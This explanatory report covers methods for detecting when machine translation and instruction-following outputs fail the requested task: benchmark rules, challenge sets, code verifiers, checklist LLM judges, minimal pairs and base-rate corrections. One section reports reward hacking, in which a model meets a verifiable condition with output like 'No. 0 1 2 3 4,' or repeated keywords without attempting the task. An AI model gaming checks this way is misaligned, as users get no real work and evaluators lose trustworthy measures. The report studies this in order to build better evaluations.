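Some developers are turning away from human labels. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on Cohere's translation model, reports that an error detector trained on human labels alone was only marginally better than the baseline, possibly because the labels were inconsistent. Cohere switched to labels from a strong LLM judge, which may be more consistent, but the detector will then tend to miss whatever the judge misses.

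### Instructions enter the test in 2026

WMT changed its rules for the 2026 conference. In its call for translation systems, WMT (2026) announced that each sample would come with instructions about formality, glossaries, file formats or style, and that failing to follow them would count as a translation error. The organizers also planned to have people rate every system except obviously broken ones, instead of using automatic scores to decide which to drop.

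This removes two of the 2025 data's weaknesses. Broken conditions now count against the output, and failures that the automatic filter misses are no longer more likely to reach the raters than failures it catches. But under the new design, people rate fewer and fewer outputs from systems that appear weak, according to WMT's overview of the evaluation task, so a system that keeps failing will contribute fewer rated failures.

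Metrics may now use the instructions too. WMT's detailed rules encourage developers to consult them, though the instructions come separately from the main test file. Developers submit the errors their program finds, and the organizers calculate a score by starting at 100 and subtracting 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. A single major error that covers the whole segment brings the score to 0.

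Under this conversion, a program that marks the sentence about Canberra as one long major error gives it 0, as it should. A translation with an added note marked as a major error gets 90. An informal "du" where the user asked for "Sie" might pass as a minor error, which the rules define as an imperfection or stylistic issue that leaves the core message intact. That translation would still get 97.5. IFMTBench gives 0 to an output that misses one required glossary term. The WMT conversion makes sense for overall quality, but it can deduct fewer points for breaking a client's firm requirement than for an awkward phrase or two.

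The conference program on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the organizers' findings under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". That result is about which models evaluate quality well. For the same reasons as in 2025, an overall agreement score would not show whether those models catch broken instructions.

### Tests that start from the failure

A challenge set avoids the problem of rarity because it contains only cases that a metric might get wrong. According to the WMT task description, one team writes the examples, the metric developers score them without knowing the intended answers, and the first team analyzes the scores. If a set pairs each of 500 good translations with a wrong-task output, and a metric scores the wrong output higher in 200 pairs, its error rate is 40%, with no ordinary translations to lower it.

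The best known of these sets, ACES, covers 68 types of translation accuracy error. An average over that many types can hide a weakness in one of them, just as a system average can, so the useful scores for task fidelity are those for individual types. MSLC25 is narrower, but its empty and wrong-language outputs are closer to instruction-following failures.

CoDrift, another test set from 2025, comes even closer to the case where a model gives an answer instead of a translation. Its 3,326 examples, in three language pairs, begin as faithful translations and then drift into fluent text unrelated to the source. Language models wrote the continuations, with controlled variation in length and closeness to the topic. Lavie and colleagues report that CometKiwi and MetricX often give these outputs high scores. The outputs test a metric better than unrelated sentences do, because part of each output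 is correct and the rest can stay on topic. But unlike the sentence about Canberra, every example still starts with a translation.

Artificial errors can be poor stand-ins for real ones. *Pterodactyl* (2026), an entry in that year's evaluation task, created 1,000 faulty segments in Northern Sámi, a language with little data, by inserting random words or source text, deleting words and altering punctuation. The paper calls the result somewhat artificial. A metric that finds all of these errors may still accept a well-written answer that ignores the instruction, because such an answer may contain none of them.

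A challenge set also does not measure how often a failure occurs in practice, so it can supplement human ratings but not replace them. LLMBar is a challenge set for judges of instruction following. For translation, the 2026 program includes a set on refusal, overgeneration and hallucination called "I'm Sorry, I Can't Translate That", but it belongs to the track that tests translation systems. It can show which systems refuse, but someone would have to run the metrics on those refusals to find out which metrics detect them.

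## What a task-fidelity check has to detect

Researchers can keep their quality metrics and add a separate check for the outputs those metrics overrate. The check would decide whether an output did the task, and the metric would score how well. The failures described so far imply six requirements for such a check:

1. Know the instruction, since the sentence about Canberra is a correct answer but not a translation.
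2. Identify the operation the output performs, such as translating, answering, summarizing or explaining the source.
3. Identify the language and, where it matters, the dialect and script.
4. Verify each condition separately, because one missing glossary term barely changes the overall impression of a long text.
5. Separate refusals and blanks from bad attempts. A new prompt may cure a refusal, while a bad translation usually calls for a better model.
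6. Leave clumsy but faithful outputs alone. A check that rejects "What town is the head city from Australia?" is just another quality metric.

No single instrument described below meets all six.

### Surface cues and language identification

The simplest checks look for visible signs of failure. The deployed translation system described in *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (Yu, 2026) rejects blank outputs, outputs that contain phrases from its own prompt, and outputs with a lot of untranslated source text. Names often stay the same in translation, so the system counts leftover English only in long runs.

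Another rule checks longer passages for missing text. It rejects an output that keeps fewer than 70% of the source's paragraphs and is less than 15% of the source's length. Yu set these limits low to avoid false alarms, so a translation that drops half of a document would normally pass.

The rules classified all 14 of Yu's test cases correctly, but Yu wrote those cases to test the rules and says they cannot show how often the rules fail on real outputs. An indirectly worded refusal can look like ordinary text. The sentence about Canberra passes every rule because it is not blank, contains no German and repeats nothing from the prompt.

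Checking which language a text is in requires its own tool. *ReasonIF* (2025), a test of whether models follow instructions while they reason, uses simple code to verify every other kind of condition, but it uses a trained language-identification program for language because hand-written rules detect languages poorly. Such a program would catch most Ukrainian outputs submitted as Russian. However, it would also wrongly flag a web address that the model was right to leave unchanged, and it would pass an answer in the requested language even if that answer didn't do the task.

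Comparing the output with a known answer, as Miceli-Barone and Sun did with a data set that included answers, can catch that last case. For sources without answers, a researcher could ask a model to answer or continue the text and then compare the output being checked with that response. Such comparisons find only the wrong tasks that someone thought of in advance.

### Verifiers in the style of IFEval and IFBench

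Programs are best at checking conditions that a few lines of code can verify. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts that combine requests with 25 types of condition, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or no commas.

Even for these conditions, an exact match can reject an output that complies. If a prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake", a model may put the sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold text break the match. IFEval therefore has a strict score and a loose one. The loose check tests eight versions of each output, with different combinations of the formatting marks, the first line and the last line removed, and passes the output if any version complies. GPT-4 met every condition on 76.9% of prompts by the strict score and 79.3% by the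 loose one.

The loose check can also miss real failures. If the user asked for a translation and nothing else, deleting the line "Here is the translation:" removes the words that violated the instruction.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, which adds 58 harder types of condition, such as requiring two statements for every question. Like IFEval, it checks whether a response meets these conditions, not whether it fulfills the main request. A response can therefore pass without doing what the user asked, as *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) shows. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a substantial explanation, which three LLM judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model's whole output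 was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The judges rated this 2.00, but the program that checks the condition passed it.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable when a strict condition leaves less room for an answer, but this output meets the condition without attempting the task. BLEU and COMET miss the opposite failure, where the output performs the task but violates the condition.

Training a model on such a check makes the problem worse. Across five setups with small models, Yoon and colleagues found that rewarding verified conditions raised the average IFBench score from 27.0 to 44.9 but lowered the quality rating from 4.51 to 2.96. A single LLM judge gave the quality ratings in these tests. In an extreme example from Pyatkin and colleagues' own training, the prompt posed a math problem about the price of potted flowers and required certain keywords, and the model wrote the keywords over and over.

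Yoon and colleagues' remedy is to measure how probable an output is under the original model, given the request without the conditions. Five bare numbers are an unlikely response to a request for an explanation. Rewarding high probability without limit led models to repeat phrases, so the method gives a bonus only within a range set by two of the original model's responses. The average IFBench score then rose to 34.6, and quality stayed about level at 4.59. They designed this as a training reward, but it might also work as a rough test of whether an output addresses the request.

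The programs themselves can be wrong. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports an IFEval prompt that required at least four "#" characters, although the program could count only the letters a to z. Another prompt told the model to repeat a sentence that contained commas but to use no commas.

A zero pass rate can mean that a task is hard rather than that its checking program is broken. In *ComplexIF* (2026), 12 models failed all 369 attempts at a story whose 26 sentences had to begin with A to Z in order, but Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 4 of 31. The same benchmark has three tasks whose reference responses fail the tasks' checks after a software update. Running every checking program on an output known to comply would reveal most such faults.

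### Checklists instead of one overall verdict

Simple code can't check tone, topic or the choice of operation, so researchers use LLM judges. A judge can either give one overall verdict or answer a list of yes-or-no questions, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly favors using a list of questions.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs on 820 pieces of writing, 429 of which broke at least one condition. GPT-4.1 was the judge in every design. The table shows the paper's counts converted to shares of the 429 outputs that broke a condition and of the 391 that complied.

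| Design | Violations caught | Compliant outputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 19% | 0.5% |
| One verdict, with an optimized step-by-step prompt | 90% | 44% |
| Discussion among three roles | 73% | 15% |
| A separate question for each condition | 81% | 13% |
| Separate questions, with code where possible | 95% | 5% |

With a simple prompt, the judge passed four out of five outputs that broke a condition. An optimized prompt caught nine out of ten such outputs but also flagged more than four in ten compliant ones. Asking separate questions gave a better balance between catching violations and passing compliant outputs. Using code improved it further, largely because GPT-4.1 estimates word counts instead of counting.

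The same researchers built the benchmark and the winning design. The benchmark suits that design because code can verify eight of the benchmark's ten types of condition. Its results are also little evidence of how well the design detects wrong-task outputs, such as answers in place of translations. The full design needs a capable model. GPT-4o-mini did worse with it than with a single verdict, partly because it used code to check topics, for instance by searching a text for the word "education".

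The judge's accuracy also depends on how it receives the questions. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,486 yes-or-no questions about real outputs. When GPT-4.1 explained its reasoning before answering a sample of these, it reached 82.2% accuracy with one question per call and 70.4% with the whole list at once. Without the reasoning, the figures were 75.5% and 63.4%. The accuracy measure gives equal weight to conditions met and conditions missed.

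This comparison probably favors asking questions one at a time. To build the collection, Pan and colleagues had four models answer whole lists at once and discarded every question on which the models agreed, so the remaining questions were hard to answer with the whole-list method. Many of the labels came from answers that the same models all gave when asked one question at a time. Human annotators agreed with the labels on 85% of a sample, which gives the labels some independent support, but the true advantage of single questions may be smaller than 12 points.

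Questions about whether the output completed the task matter most for detecting wrong-task outputs. They were harder than average for three of the four judges that Pan and colleagues analyzed by question type. GPT-4o got 66% of them right, compared with 71% overall, and o3-mini got 72%, compared with 81%.

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) are more skeptical of checklists in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* They tested GPT-4o and seven smaller models as judges, using checklists that GPT-4o had written. When the judges chose between two outputs, mostly from LLMBar and similar collections, six of the eight were least accurate without a checklist. But when they scored single outputs from 1 to 5, checklists did not consistently help.

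The human scores in that second test correlated only weakly with each other, at 0.35 and 0.52 on its two parts, so even a perfect judge could not have matched them closely. GPT-4o's checklists also missed some items that people wrote, and these tended to concern the format of the output. An automatic checklist can therefore omit the same conditions that quality scores ignore.

Fixed checklists make LLM judges more consistent. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, replaced free scoring on general qualities with a checklist written once for each question, and the correlation between judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82. The judges could still share mistakes, and the paper leaves comparison with human experts to later work.

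To catch omissions, a checklist also has to come from the reference, because a list of the answer's claims doesn't show what the answer leaves out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had judges decide whether a reference fully supported an answer, with omissions counting against it. On a set of questions with several valid answers, GPT-4.1 was right 56.5% of the time when it listed the claims in the answer and verified each one, 72.0% when it made one overall judgment, and 93.3% when it listed the claims in the reference and looked for each in the answer.

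Zhang made the incomplete answers by dropping half of the reference's content, which favors the winning method. On 60 answers that Zhang labeled by hand under a looser standard, listing the answer's claims did slightly better than making one overall judgment. But checking instructions resembles the strict case, because an output must meet every condition, so the questions should come from the instruction and the source.

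For the German question about Australia's capital, the list might cover whether the output is a question, whether it asks for the same information as the source, and whether it contains anything besides the translation. A language-identification program can check that the output is in English. The clumsy translation passes because no item covers how natural the English is.

### Minimal pairs

A check that does well on ordinary outputs may be measuring length, polish or word overlap with the reference. A minimal pair removes these shortcuts. It consists of two outputs for the same source, matched in length and in overlap with the reference, where one does the requested task badly and the other does a different task well.

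In this translation example, the source is "Welche Stadt ist die Hauptstadt von Australien?" and the reference is "Which city is the capital of Australia?" The two outputs below each have six words, share five of them with the reference, and score 0.77 on ROUGE-1 and 0.62 on ROUGE-L.

| Output | "Translate this into English" | "Answer this in English" |
|---|---|---|
| "What is capital city of Australia?" | Pass | Fail |
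| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | Fail | Pass |

A sound check must rank the clumsy question first under the translation instruction and the answer first under the other instruction. BLEU still scores the answer higher because it contains a longer run of matching words, so the two outputs score equally on some overlap metrics but not all.

The second instruction makes the test much stricter. A metric that doesn't take the instruction as input ranks the outputs the same way both times, so it gets one of the two rankings right, however well it measures quality. If researchers give credit only when both rankings are right, such a metric scores zero, while random guessing scores 25%.

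A summarization example uses this invented article: "The town council voted on Tuesday to close Mill Road bridge for repairs. Engineers found cracks in two of its supports last month. The work will cost £2 million and take six months." The reference summary is "The council will close Mill Road bridge for six months to repair cracked supports."

| Output | "Summarize the article in one sentence" | "Give an opinion on the decision in one sentence" |
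|---|---|---|
| "Council will be shutting Mill Road bridge six months because supports is cracked." | Pass | Fail |
| "The council should repair Mill Road bridge without shutting it for six months." | Fail | Pass |

The two outputs each have 13 words, nine of which appear in the reference, and score 0.67 on ROUGE-1 and 0.59 on ROUGE-L. Under the first instruction, a reliable task-fidelity check must rank the ungrammatical summary above the well-written opinion.

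Each output also needs its own pass or fail label. Su and colleagues decided against LLMBar because it labels which of two outputs is better, and the better one may still break a condition. The test should include a good translation too. If the check gives it a higher task-fidelity score than the clumsy translation, the check is still measuring quality.

Blank outputs, refusals and outputs in a distant language cannot match a translation in length and overlap, so they need ordinary test cases. Glossary terms and forms of address can easily be tested with matched pairs. For example, a stiff translation that uses the required formal "Sie" can be paired with a smooth one that uses the informal "du".

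### Most flags can be wrong when failures are rare

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 100 of them fail the task. A check catches 95% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the other outputs.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the task | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Did the task | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 flags, or 32%, are correct. The check is still useful, because someone looking for failures can find nearly all the failures by reading 293 outputs instead of 10,000. But a researcher who counts every flag as a failure would report a failure rate of 2.9% when the true rate is 1%.

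The share of correct flags depends on how common failures are. If 3,000 of the 10,000 outputs failed, the same check would raise 2,990 flags, and 95% of them would be right. Benchmarks for checks usually contain about as many bad outputs as good ones, which makes flags look more reliable than they will be in use. On Su and colleagues' benchmark, 96% of the best design's flags were right. If only 1% of outputs failed and the error rates stayed the same, about 17% of its flags would be right.

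*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports an extreme case of false alarms. GPT-5-Pro was told to judge conservatively whether outputs followed the format and structure specified in their prompts. In an audit, people reviewed 20 of the outputs and found that all 20 had followed the explicit instructions, so every failure the model had reported among them was mistaken.

If researchers know both error rates, they can correct the estimate:

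true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.0293 − 0.02) ÷ (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.01, the true rate. When failures are rare, the corrected estimate is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the researcher believed that rate was 1.5% instead of 2%, the estimate would rise from 1% to 1.5%.

Measuring the false-alarm rate that precisely requires testing the check on many faithful outputs. Even if it raises no false alarms on 200 of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, which would mean about 150 wrong flags in the example. The test outputs should also include some that are faithful but badly written. If a check wrongly flags 5% of a weaker system's outputs because they read badly, that system will get 590 flags instead of 293 and appear to fail twice as often, although its real failure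 rate is the same.

A second check on the flagged outputs can remove most false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first check and made its mistakes independently, it would keep about 90 of the 95 real failures and 4 of the 198 false alarms. Two LLM judges are unlikely to be that independent, given how many errors the judges in PRIMEAPE shared. A person or a different kind of program is a safer choice for the second check.

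### Zeroing failures or reporting them separately

To make detected failures count in the results, Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the COMET score of every blank or wrong-language output to zero before averaging. They also advise researchers to look at BLEU or chrF, which already give such outputs very low scores.

Zeroing the scores of failed outputs still gives each system a single number, so it suits a ranking of many systems. It also treats blank outputs the way the guidelines for human raters do, and it makes failures visible in the average score. When 5% of the Russian translations came out in Ukrainian, the system's average COMET score fell from 0.853 to 0.850 without zeroing, and to 0.810 with it.

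The main objection to the average of 0.810 is that it does not show what went wrong. A system that always writes Russian but translates less well could have the same average. Its developer would need a better translator, whereas the developer of the system scored here needs to rerun the one output in twenty that is not in Russian.

Zeroing also creates an odd order among bad outputs. An accurate translation into Ukrainian scores 0, while unrelated sentences in Russian keep their average score of 0.463 because they are in the right language.

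False alarms also distort scores under this method. In the 10,000-output example, zeroing 198 good translations would lower the average by about 0.017, roughly twice the effect of zeroing the 95 real failures. If every system in a comparison has the same false alarms, most of that loss cancels out, but a check that tends to flag clumsy writing will lower some systems' scores more than others. Zeroing is therefore safest for blank outputs, which a program can identify with near certainty, and for languages that are easy to tell apart.

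The alternative is to report the failure rate beside the quality score. Readers can then decide how much a failure matters to them, which will differ between a chat user and someone filling a database. Yoon and colleagues' training results show why both numbers are useful, because the rise in verified conditions looked like progress until it was compared with the quality ratings. Sun and colleagues also report instruction following and xCOMET separately, although their instruction-following score multiplies the conditions together.

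A pass rate and a quality score do not produce a ranking unless one system is better on both. If the quality score averages only the outputs that passed, a system can improve its score by refusing the hardest sentences. Comparing systems only on sentences where all of them passed avoids this, but with many systems, few sentences may remain, and they will probably be easy ones.

For most research papers, it seems better to report failures and quality separately. The table could give the rate of each kind of failure over all inputs, then the quality score on the inputs that every system handled. A competition that needs one ranking can add an average that counts failures as zero, as long as it also publishes the failure rates.
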